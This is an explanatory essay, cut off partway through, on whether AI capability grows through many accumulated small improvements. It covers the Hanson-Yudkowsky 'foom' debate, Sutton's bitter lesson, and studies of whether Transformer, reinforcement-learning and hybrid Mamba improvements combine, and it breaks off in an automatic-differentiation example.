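Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had a long debate in which a central issue was whether general intelligence can be built up through accumulation. The debate began in 2008 on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local jump in capability, in which one AI improves itself until, within weeks or hours, it is far ahead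 of everything else. Yudkowsky gave a more than 10% chance that a hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Hanson gave it less than 1%.

Much of this gap came from a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If there are a few very powerful ones, the first team to find one could get far ahead, but if there are thousands of small ones, no team can find enough of them alone.

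Hanson expects thousands of building blocks. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he describes intelligence as having many tools, none fully general. In the debate he compared a mind to New York, which is valuable because many details fit together. Nobody fully understands how they do, and no theory of cities would let a planner design a vastly better one from scratch. In a proposal to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he listed a "relatively steady accumulation of software tools" as one route to human-level AI, alongside computer emulations of human brains and a breakthrough in mind design.

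Hanson's evidence is mostly historical. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from small improvements, and that big ideas usually need many small ones before they work. The best locomotives since about 1800 improved in some jumps, but the largest jumps are a small part of the total improvement. Hanson also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became dramatically more productive than other teams, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks Engelbart had the key insights but lacked the thousands of small ones that come from a large community of users and builders.

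Yudkowsky drew his evidence from human minds. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which suggests a shared factor. People also make systematic errors in reasoning, so there is room for a better design. And humans dominate chimpanzees, although the two have similar brains and share about 95% of their DNA. Yudkowsky inferred that a few changes in design can make an enormous difference.

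Hanson answered that the human advantage came from culture. Language let people pass on discoveries precisely, and once enough had accumulated, chimpanzees could not catch up. He thought the correlation between abilities could have a mundane cause, such as brain chemistry. Both readings fit the comparison with chimpanzees, but a single case can't settle much.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat and his colleagues had been entering by hand since the 1980s. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules and that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and thought serious AI projects might want to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had hardly any knowledge to import. As a test, he proposed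 replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. He argued that a chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would be left with links between meaningless strings. Hanson objected that people couldn't hold a conversation either if somebody replaced all their words.

The two positions led to different predictions, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) compares some of them with what happened.

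| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | The review's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky was right: modern systems don't need it |
| Would AI designs converge, so that one team's improvements helped others? | Yes | Improvements would mostly stay where they were made | Hanson was right: most of the field uses neural networks, and often Transformers |
| Could AI systems share learned content? | Yes, more easily as designs converged | With difficulty, even between systems of the same design | Hanson was right |
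| What would matter most? | Knowledge and hardware | Algorithms | Hanson was closer: progress required vastly more computation |

The reviewer gives Hanson a slight overall lead. The verdict on computation seems well supported, since Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The verdict on sharing is less so because, as a commenter pointed out, averaging the weights of two models generally requires them to have the same starting weights and some early training in common, which rules out most pairs of language models.

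Another commenter raised a bigger problem for Hanson. Anyone who thought intelligence requires custom engineering for each skill should have expected deep learning to fail, but a single training recipe produced models that can translate, write code and answer questions about law. Hanson was right that an AI would need an enormous amount of content, but that content came from training a fairly general network on human writing, without anyone having to enter it fact by fact or build a tool for each subject.

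His view holds up better as a description of research. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, sets out the arguments about how far current methods can go. One argument is that the past 10 to 15 years of progress came from small and medium-sized improvements, without any big paradigm shift. If so, many small steps in research have led to models that look very little like a box of separate tools.

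Even a single striking advance can be hard to classify. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and had a simpler design than earlier versions. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky noted that in about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than human players. He took this as evidence that a better and simpler architecture can bring very fast gains. Hanson counted the program as one more general tool among many. In AI Impacts' interview, he called its predecessor, AlphaGo, a lump, though one in keeping with the past 70 years of computing. AlphaGo Zero was also less new than it looks, because it used residual networks, which researchers had developed for recognising images.

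Hanson has said he would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. Experiments on AI systems can measure how much difference a single innovation makes.

### Leventov's forecast

In 2023, Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, made a more specific forecast than either of them. Researchers had just introduced Mamba, a second kind of layer that could compete with the Transformer block on text, and some early experiments suggested that mixing kinds of layers made learning more efficient than using one kind alone. Leventov expected the variety of layers to grow. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and made three conjectures.

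1. AGI could come from about five core types of neural block, a few dozen classical algorithms to direct them, and one or two dozen tools, such as a physics simulator, a symbolic mathematics engine and a theorem prover.
2. This design wouldn't be the best possible, but its computing efficiency would probably be within a factor of ten of the best. Developers would have put so much work into understanding and monitoring its block types that they would keep using them.
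3. The Transformer block is very likely to be in the first AGI and to outlast it. Developers have already invested heavily in it, and it occupies a useful extreme, because it is especially good at working with the details of what is currently in front of it. State-space layers are better at long-term memorisation.

His parts total between 40 and 80, about as many as Clune listed, but most would be much easier to combine. A theorem prover, for example, takes a formal statement and returns a proof or a failure, so its developers can rewrite it without retraining the network that calls it. But the neural blocks adapt to each other during training, so Clune's worries about interaction apply most to them.

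Leventov's main opponents expect a new kind of block to replace all the existing ones, as the Transformer replaced the LSTM in most language systems. One commenter on his post expected AGI to use more ideas from neuroscience, and thought the resulting designs would differ so fundamentally from today's that findings about current models would be hard to apply to them. Another thought the two views were compatible, because researchers could discover a few excellent new blocks and add them to the existing ones, while automated methods searched for good ways to combine them.

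NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models fit this last description, since they have many Mamba layers and few attention layers. But they only partly support the third conjecture, because attention remains in them while losing most of its role. The first conjecture is harder to test, because Leventov named only three of the five block types, one of them tentatively, and allowed for "perhaps a few more".

He also warned that understanding every component would not be enough to understand the whole system. He had made this point about other modular designs, including one by Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building broad capability from many specialised AI services. Suppose one component summarises medical studies accurately but omits minor caveats, and another recommends treatments as if the summaries were complete. Each may pass its own tests, but together they can recommend a drug to patients whom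 an omitted caveat excluded. The fault lies in the mismatch between the components, so someone who inspects them separately may never find it. Leventov therefore called for theories of how systems made from different kinds of components behave as a whole.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the history of AI is evidence against relying on carefully designed parts. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods which exploit computation have ultimately been the most effective, by a large margin. In his account, computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but a single research project is too short for this to make much difference. Researchers therefore treat the amount of computation as fixed and look for an advantage in human knowledge. This always helps at first, but the gains eventually level off, and the added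 complexity can make it harder to benefit from more computation.

He gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with self-play, which taught them to judge how good a position was. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, teams that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to teams using hidden Markov models. These statistical models infer the most probable words behind a recording. In the last case, which Clune also uses, neural networks replaced handmade visual detectors.

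Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetry. Because the world is endlessly complex, he argues, they should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover its complexity. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. On this view, entries on Clune's list such as causal reasoning and theory of mind are poor candidates for separate parts, since a good learner should acquire them from experience.

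The history is more mixed than Sutton suggests. IBM's Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, won by combining search with a large amount of human chess knowledge. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, which its designers had chosen with help from grandmasters. Sutton can reply that later programs learned to evaluate positions for themselves and became much stronger, which is the long-run pattern he describes.

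It is also unclear how far the lesson extends. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025) accepts that computation combined with general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems this holds for and what researchers should do about the rest. Sutton's examples all have either plentiful data or practice that is easy to repeat. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, each with a definite winner, but a program that designs economic policy can't try out millions of policies on a real country.

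### What counts as building in knowledge

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that image recognition, one of deep learning's greatest successes, depends on convolution, which people designed. Sutton grants in his essay that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights across the whole image. With a 3-by-3 grid, it needs only nine weights for a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels. A layer that connected each of the 1,024 pixels to each of 1,024 outputs would need more than a million, and would have to learn to recognize a cat's ear separately at every position. A convolutional layer doesn't have to, because its designers built in their knowledge that an ear looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

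People also had to design the parts that let networks benefit from more computation. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft compared ordinary image networks with 20 and 56 layers. The 56-layer network used more computation but did worse, even on its training images. With residual connections, deeper networks did better. Attention also helped networks use more computation. An LSTM has to read a text one token after another, while attention can compare all the tokens at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

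Most of this is compatible with Sutton's argument, because he objects to building in knowledge about particular subjects, such as a table of English speech sounds. A residual connection contains no such knowledge. One practical test is whether engineers have to redesign a part when the subject changes. The same residual connection works for pictures, board games and text, but a table of speech sounds is useless for playing Go.

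Convolution falls in between. It assumes that neighbouring values belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. These assumptions are reasonable for photographs but useless for a table of customer records whose columns could be in any order. In 2020, researchers at Google tested the value of these assumptions by cutting pictures into patches and feeding them to a Transformer with very little built-in information about images. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size after pretraining on 1.3 million pictures, but better after pretraining on about 300 million. The built-in knowledge helped when data was scarce and became a handicap when there was more of it, as Sutton would predict.

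The same distinction appears in a reinforcement learning study described in Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson*. The study compared improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning with general methods for keeping neural-network training stable, and the general methods did significantly better across a variety of environments. This supports Sutton, but the general methods were also building blocks that people had designed and other researchers could reuse.

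The bitter lesson is therefore compatible with progress through accumulation, if the accumulated mechanisms are mostly general. But each mechanism has to keep helping as computation and data grow, which is a demanding test. Researchers usually try new ideas on small models, where they can run many experiments, and the patch experiment shows that such a trial can favor a method that turns out worse at larger scale.

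## Do separately discovered improvements add up?

Most machine-learning papers report that one change made an existing system better. If research advances by accumulating such changes, a system that combines many of them should improve by roughly the sum of their individual gains. Researchers have tested this by removing parts from working systems, adding many published changes to one model, and competing to train a small model as quickly as possible.

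### What independent gains would look like

To compare improvements, researchers need a common unit. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is how many times as much computation the old method needs to match it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the example of an innovation that halves the computation needed to reach a certain loss, which has a gain of 2.

If two improvements are independent, their gains multiply. Suppose a model takes 600 units of computation to reach a given loss. A method with a gain of 2 cuts this to 300, and a method with a gain of 3 cuts it to 200. Together they should cut it to 100, a gain of 6. Even modest improvements could therefore combine into a large one. Ten independent gains of 1.5 would give a total gain of about 58.

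Improvements can also overlap when they fix the same problem. One might give a gain of 2 alone and another a gain of 3, while the two together give only 3. Or they can depend on each other, like the memory and planner in the earlier example, which worked well only as a pair.

Researchers usually measure a component's contribution with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or reverts that component in the finished system. The measured contribution can be very different when the same component is added to the old system instead. The table shows three invented cases, with the old system's efficiency set to 1.

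| Case | With A only | With B only | With both | Prediction from adding each part to the old system | Prediction from removing each part from the finished system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Overlapping | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Dependent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Ablations make overlapping parts look less important than they are, because when one is removed, the other still provides much of the same benefit. If two parts depend on each other, removing either one loses their joint gain, so adding up the ablation results counts that gain twice. A sum larger than the true total gain is therefore a sign of dependence, although people often read it as a sign of overlap.

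### Where the efficiency of language models came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million weights, varied one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

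Most of the gains were small. Normalising before each part of the block instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87 times. AdamW, a popular *optimiser* (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), gave a gain of 1.67 times over a simpler one. Rotary position embeddings gave a gain of 1.44 times over the original sines and cosines, and a gated activation function called SwiGLU gave 1.17 times. The choice of *learning-rate schedule*, which sets how large the weight changes are at each stage of training, made less than 5% difference.

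They then reverted four components at once: the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this "Retro Transformer", but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that Transformers replaced, and measured a gain of 7.9 times against a predicted 21.7. The prediction was too high by a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons, so those four components account for almost all of the shortfall in the LSTM comparison.

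These predictions came from ablations and were too high, which fits dependence better than overlap. Gundlach and colleagues similarly suggest that a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car no longer suits it. Old normalisation may also hurt a modern Transformer more than it hurt the original one. If so, the parts do work together, but multiplying the gains measured in separate ablations doesn't give the total.

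The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many model sizes. When the team used individual training runs instead, the four changes gave a gain of 2.7 times, much closer to 3.55, and the gain over the LSTM fell to 5.9 times.

#### Gains that grow with scale

An overall gain of 7.9 times is a long way from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained models of different sizes: the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation. They fitted each network's loss, minus a floor of 1.9 that no model can get below, to a power law. It falls as $C^{-0.093}$ for the modern Transformer and as $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM. The computation $C_L$ that an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with $C$ therefore grows as

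$$C_L\propto C^{0.093/0.067}\approx C^{1.39},\qquad \frac{C_L}{C}\propto C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The team estimates that the advantage is roughly 77 times at the scale of 2017 models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 7.2 times from published results, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A single estimate is hard to interpret if the true gain depends so heavily on scale.

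The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, so the four later changes help by about the same factor at every size tested.

One other improvement grew with scale, but it was a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text rather than a component. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an early version. Given 100 times the computation, the rule was to use about 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 10 times each. They trained a model called Chinchilla this way, and the new rule takes no extra computation to adopt.

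Gundlach and colleagues combined all this into an estimate for 2023. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain, rebalancing weights and text gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives about 2.6-fold. The last figure includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, taken from other papers. The total gain is 3,360-fold after rounding.

Because gains multiply, their shares of the total have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. The two largest changes together give about 1,309 times, so their share is

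$$\frac{\ln 1{,}309}{\ln 3{,}360}=\frac{7.18}{8.12}\approx 88\%$$

The Transformer alone accounts for 72% and the rebalancing for 16%. This fits poorly with the expectation that progress comes from many small parts, and the Transformer resembles the single large innovation that Hanson said would change his mind. But the Transformer was mostly a new arrangement of existing parts, so its large share is compatible with progress through recombination.

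The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the finding that a few changes dominate. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had 1.6 to 29 million weights. At roughly six operations per weight per token, the usual approximation, the largest run used about $2\times10^{17}$ FLOPs. The 2023 estimate is for $1.3\times10^{22}$, more than 60,000 times as much. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve held fixed at a point within the experiments. The two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the gap, since researchers have put far less work into scaling LSTMs than into scaling Transformers.

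Scale-dependent gains also make the speed of progress hard to define. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts design with more computation each year. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, a growth rate of zero. A steady rise in measured algorithmic progress therefore doesn't prove that researchers are steadily finding new parts.

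### Do published improvements survive in another team's model?

Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested changes that had already become standard, and the typical published change has a worse record. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 modifications in one codebase at Google. They compared each version with a baseline Transformer of 223 million weights on general text prediction, three language tasks and English-to-German translation.

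Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small changes, such as a new activation function or simpler normalisation, or changes that made the model larger or slower. Other helpful ones had been developed in the codebase that the team used for its tests, which suggests that a gain can depend on implementation details the published method leaves out. The Evolved Transformer, an architecture found by automated search, also did no better overall than the baseline.

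Narang and colleagues checked whether poor implementation or unsuitable settings could explain their results. They contacted the developers of 12 techniques, and the six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. They also tried 25 new configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly and had initially reached a loss of 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. Only two configurations improved on the initial result, and the best reached 2.265. Tuning can therefore help considerably but may still not be enough to match the baseline.

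### Nineteen newer changes

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer methods and larger models. They compared 19 modifications with an unmodified baseline, which they include in their count of 20. Each model had 1.2 billion weights and trained on about 23 billion tokens. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 tests of language, knowledge and reasoning.

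Random differences between training runs can look like improvements, so the team trained the baseline three times with different random seeds. The average score was 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Of the 19 changes, six scored more than two standard deviations above this average, six scored more than two below it, and seven were too close to tell.

Testing so many changes creates another problem. If none of them had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^{19}$, or about 62%. The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by making each test 19 times stricter. Only two improvements passed:

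- Softpick scored 49.22%. With $n$ tokens to attend to, it subtracts $1/n$ from each attention share and sets negative results to zero, so the model completely ignores tokens that receive less than an average share.
- HybridNorm scored 48.96%. It normalises before attention but after the feed-forward network.

The team then trained some of the versions at 3 billion weights, using the same training settings. HybridNorm had passed a strict test at the previous size, but at this size its calculations broke down with all three random seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. The likely cause is that normalising after the feed-forward network becomes unstable in deeper models. HybridNorm might still work at this size with different training settings.

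At 3 billion weights, all seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them hadn't been distinguishable from noise at the smaller size. There was only one baseline run at 3 billion, so a baseline score that was low by chance could have inflated all seven gains. But the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation measured at 1.2 billion. The correction for 19 tests probably rejected some real improvements along with the false ones.

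#### The objection about tuning

Zhao and colleagues trained every version with the same settings. They argue that tuning each one separately would make the comparison unfair, because a method could win by being tuned more. But fixed settings favor the ordinary Transformer, which people have been tuning for years. A new method may need a different learning rate or starting values.

HyperConnections, AttnRes and LayerScale all made the 1.2-billion-weight model worse, though their developers had reported gains under other conditions. According to Zhao and colleagues, HyperConnections and AttnRes, which change how information passes between layers, had helped in larger mixture-of-experts models. LayerScale, which starts each part's contribution close to zero, had helped when its developers chose the training settings to suit it.

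The team also tested only a simplified version of HyperConnections, since the full method needs access to the input of each part of a block and their codebase didn't provide it. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the original method. It does show that combining methods can take a lot of work, because a new method may need information that the existing interface doesn't expose.

The choice of measure also matters. Sigmoid Attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that scores each token separately, raised loss by only 2.4% over the baseline but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. Zhao and colleagues think it made it harder to concentrate attention on a single token. A compute-equivalent gain based on loss alone would have missed most of this drop in accuracy.

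### QK-Norm and Selective Attention together

In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues directly tested whether two gains add up by training models with *QK-Norm*, with *Selective Attention*, and with both. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before attention compares them, which keeps the scores in a manageable range. Selective Attention uses some of the parallel attention comparisons to reduce the weight that others give to distracting tokens.

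| Version | Score at 1.2 billion weights | Score at 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.29% | 49.89% |
| QK-Norm | 48.82% | 51.29% |
| Selective Attention | 48.74% | 50.97% |
| Both | 48.52% | 51.08% |
| Both, if the gains had added | 49.27% | 52.37% |

At 1.2 billion weights, the combination scored 0.30 points below QK-Norm alone. Two single runs of the same model would typically differ by about that much, because the standard deviation of the difference between them is $0.21\times\sqrt2\approx0.29$, so the result doesn't show that adding Selective Attention did any harm.

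The evidence that the gains failed to add up is stronger. The combined gain fell 0.75 points short of the sum of the separate gains. Allowing for noise in all the scores, the standard deviation of this shortfall is about 0.38 points, so the shortfall is about two standard deviations. At 3 billion weights, the shortfall was 1.29 points, or about three standard deviations if the noise was similar.

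These scores come from adding changes to a baseline, so the shortfall suggests that the methods' benefits overlap. A plausible reason is that both methods control which tokens receive attention, so once one has corrected most of the problem, there is less for the other to fix.

Another model combined QK-Norm with GeGLU, a different activation function for the feed-forward network. At 3 billion weights, this pair had the best score of all, 51.58%. This is only weak evidence that changes to different parts of a block combine better, because the pair beat QK-Norm alone by just 0.29 points and nobody trained GeGLU by itself at that size.

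### Six improvements in one Atari player

Reinforcement learning supplies an older and more successful example. In 2013, researchers at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. For each possible action, it predicts the total future score and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. Other papers then improved it in different ways, and *Rainbow* (2017) combined six of these improvements:

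- *Double DQN* uses separate estimates to choose an action and to judge it, which reduces the tendency to overestimate future scores.
- *Prioritised replay* rehearses past experiences more often if the network predicted them badly.
- *Multi-step learning* uses the rewards from several consecutive steps instead of one.
- The *dueling architecture* estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each action would improve on it.
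- *Distributional learning* predicts the range of possible future scores as well as their average.
- *Noisy networks* add adjustable randomness to the weights, so that the program tries unfamiliar actions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the combination works because its parts repair different faults. One improves exploration, another corrects overestimated scores, and a third chooses which experiences the network should rehearse.

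Some parts helped much more than others. Removing either prioritised replay or multi-step learning sharply reduced median performance, and the full program beat either of these reduced versions in 53 of 57 games. Distributional learning made no visible difference until after the first 40 million frames, so a researcher who stopped the test early would probably have discarded it.

These ablations show that several parts still helped when the others were present, but they don't show that the gains were independent. Six parts can be combined in $2^6=64$ ways, and the full program and its six ablations cover only seven of them.

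Later work suggests that a part's value depends on the task. For example, *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) used a Rainbow-based program to control simulated bodies and removed multi-step learning, Double DQN and prioritised replay one at a time. Removing a part usually changed final performance little, though the parts sped up learning on the more complex tasks. Double DQN and prioritised replay also helped with a difficult humanoid body.

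*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same name for a different kind of combination. It combined the best settings from separate experiments, such as what the program observes and how it receives rewards, in one controller for an electricity grid. In one set of tests, versions with a single setting reverted did as well as the full combination or better. In another, the full combination did best. Choosing the winner of each experiment was therefore a reasonable start but didn't guarantee the best system.

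### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, tests more directly than most papers whether separate improvements add up. In early 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released code that trained a copy of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to a loss of 3.28 in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Contestants try to reach the same loss on the same hardware in less time, and each new record builds on the work of earlier contestants.

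*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* records a time of 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In June 2026, a post collected by Backlist reported a record of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7. The overall improvement is about 35 times:

$$\frac{2700}{180}\times\frac{180}{140}\times\frac{140}{77.34}\approx 15\times1.29\times1.81\approx 35$$

Most of this drop in training time is close to a compute-equivalent gain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that the estimated number of operations fell roughly in line with training time, while gains that didn't reduce operations contributed fairly little.

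By July 2025, the contestants had kept several changes to the network, including rotary embeddings, QK-Norm, extra connections between layers and a squared activation function. They had also changed how it learned, using a new optimiser called Muon and steadily reducing the learning rate towards the end of training. The code also used shorter attention windows for some layers and less precise numbers in the final layer. The record kept falling even after a 15-fold gain, when one outside commenter had the impression that the competition was exhausted.

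Zhao and colleagues also tested QK-Norm and the squared activation function, ReLU². Neither passed the strict statistical test at 1.2 billion weights, but both beat the baseline at 3 billion. Their inclusion in the speedrun is further evidence that they help.

The speedrun doesn't show that the gains are independent, because the successive factors above must multiply to the total whether or not the parts interact. Its strength is that each change has to improve the current recipe, so one that duplicates an earlier change sets no record and isn't included. Contestants can also retune the rest of the recipe around a new part, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately avoided.

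Further gains can take many runs to find. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports that on a related track, which counts training steps, AI coding agents cut the human record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, after about 10,000 runs.

The same format has worked for a very different kind of model. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest to train a small network that makes predictions from tables of data. The record time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup. But both contests use small models and a fixed target, so their recipes may include changes that would be useless or harmful at the scale of a commercial system.

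### Attention and Mamba in one network

Hybrid architectures combine larger parts, such as attention and Mamba layers. Mixing the two saves memory on long texts and can make a model more accurate.

*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, compared Transformer, Mamba and hybrid models of about 1 billion weights, all trained with the same amount of computation. The pure Transformer averaged 52.0% accuracy over five sets of tests, and the pure Mamba model averaged 53.5%. A hybrid with alternating attention and Mamba layers scored 54.0%, and one that ran attention and Mamba side by side within some layers scored 54.9%.

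The advantage was clearer when a model had to find a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. The models had trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the Transformer's accuracy fell to almost zero, and Mamba had trouble with numbers far back in the text. Both hybrids still found the number reliably in texts about 1.5 times as long as those in training, which neither the Transformer nor Mamba managed alone.

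The arrangement matters as much as the choice of parts. Equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers gave the lowest loss, but about one attention layer for every five Mamba layers gave a better balance of quality and speed. Hybrids with an attention layer at the front did worse than models built only from attention layers or only from Mamba layers. Bae and colleagues found that an attention layer in that position spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole text, and they suspect that this conflicts with Mamba's focus on nearby tokens. These layers all have compatible inputs and outputs, so such a conflict would not cause an error in the code.

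They also tested whether mixture-of-experts layers would still help in a hybrid. In models trained on equal amounts of text, these layers raised the Transformer's accuracy by 3.8 points, from 52.0% to 55.8%. The side-by-side hybrid was 2.7 points better than the Transformer without them. If the two gains had added, the hybrid with experts would have scored 58.5%, but it scored 56.9%. So the combination kept about three-quarters of the expected gain:

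$$\frac{56.9-52.0}{3.8+2.7}=\frac{4.9}{6.5}\approx 75\%$$

This may understate how well the two combine, because the Transformer with experts had more total weights than the hybrid (3.79 billion against 3.27 billion) and used about a fifth more computation. Mixture-of-experts layers replace the feed-forward network, while hybridisation changes the attention layers, so they should be less likely to interfere with each other than two changes to attention.

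Developers have used the combination in much larger models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Bae and colleagues also list IBM's Granite 4.0 and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS among the models that mix attention with Mamba. Companies would be unlikely to pay to train such large models if the benefits of the parts cancelled each other out, though adoption doesn't prove that every gain carries over.

### When improvements combine

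Gains seem most likely to add up when the changes repair different faults, as most of Rainbow's do, or alter different parts of a block. They tend to overlap when two changes act on the same thing, such as the distribution of attention. They can disappear or become losses when a change no longer suits its surroundings, such as the neighbouring layers, training settings or model size.

These patterns help researchers guess which combinations to try, but they still have to train the models. Testing every pair of the 19 changes in the Tencent study would take 171 runs. At 1.2 billion weights, each run takes 16 hours on a machine with eight chips, so one machine would need 114 days. At 3 billion weights, each run took about three days on two machines, so testing every pair on those machines would take well over a year, even without repeats to measure noise.

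The speedrun avoids most of this work by testing each new change only against the current best recipe. That needs one comparison per change instead of one per pair, but it will usually miss two changes that help only when combined. Improvements therefore accumulate best when many people can run the same recipe and easily replace one part of it, which depends on how the code is written.

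## How does a software library make a method replaceable?

Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun can try a new activation function by editing a line or two. Their code uses PyTorch, a library that runs the arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), computes the gradients and tracks the weights. Without such a library, they might have to derive new formulas and rewrite part of the training code for each change.

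### Tensors and gradients

A *tensor* is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. For example, eight sentences of ten tokens, with a vector of 512 entries for each token, make a tensor of 8 × 10 × 512. Layers take tensors and return tensors, so one layer can use another's output whenever the shapes fit. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) describes how other software can use the same data, because a PyTorch tensor can share its memory with an array from NumPy, Python's standard array library. Converting one into the other copies no data, so it takes the same short time at any size.

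Training also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. Researchers used to derive gradients by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, 2015). A computer can estimate them by changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network, but a network with a million weights would then need about a million runs for a single update.

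*Automatic differentiation* avoids both problems. Any numerical program comes down to elementary operations, such as multiplications and logarithms, and the library has a derivative rule for each of them. It records the operations as they run, then works backwards through the record and combines their derivatives with the chain rule. Baydin and colleagues use this example, with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=5$:

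$$y=\ln x_1+x_1x_2-\sin x_2$$

The forward run gives $0.693+10+0.959=11.652$. The backward run then finds how strongly each input affects $y$:

- $x_1$ acts through the logarithm, which contributes 1/2, and through the product, which contributes 5. Its gradient is 5.5.
- $x_2$ acts through the product, which contributes 2, and through the sine, which contributes $-\cos 5\approx-0.284$. Its gradient is about 1.716.

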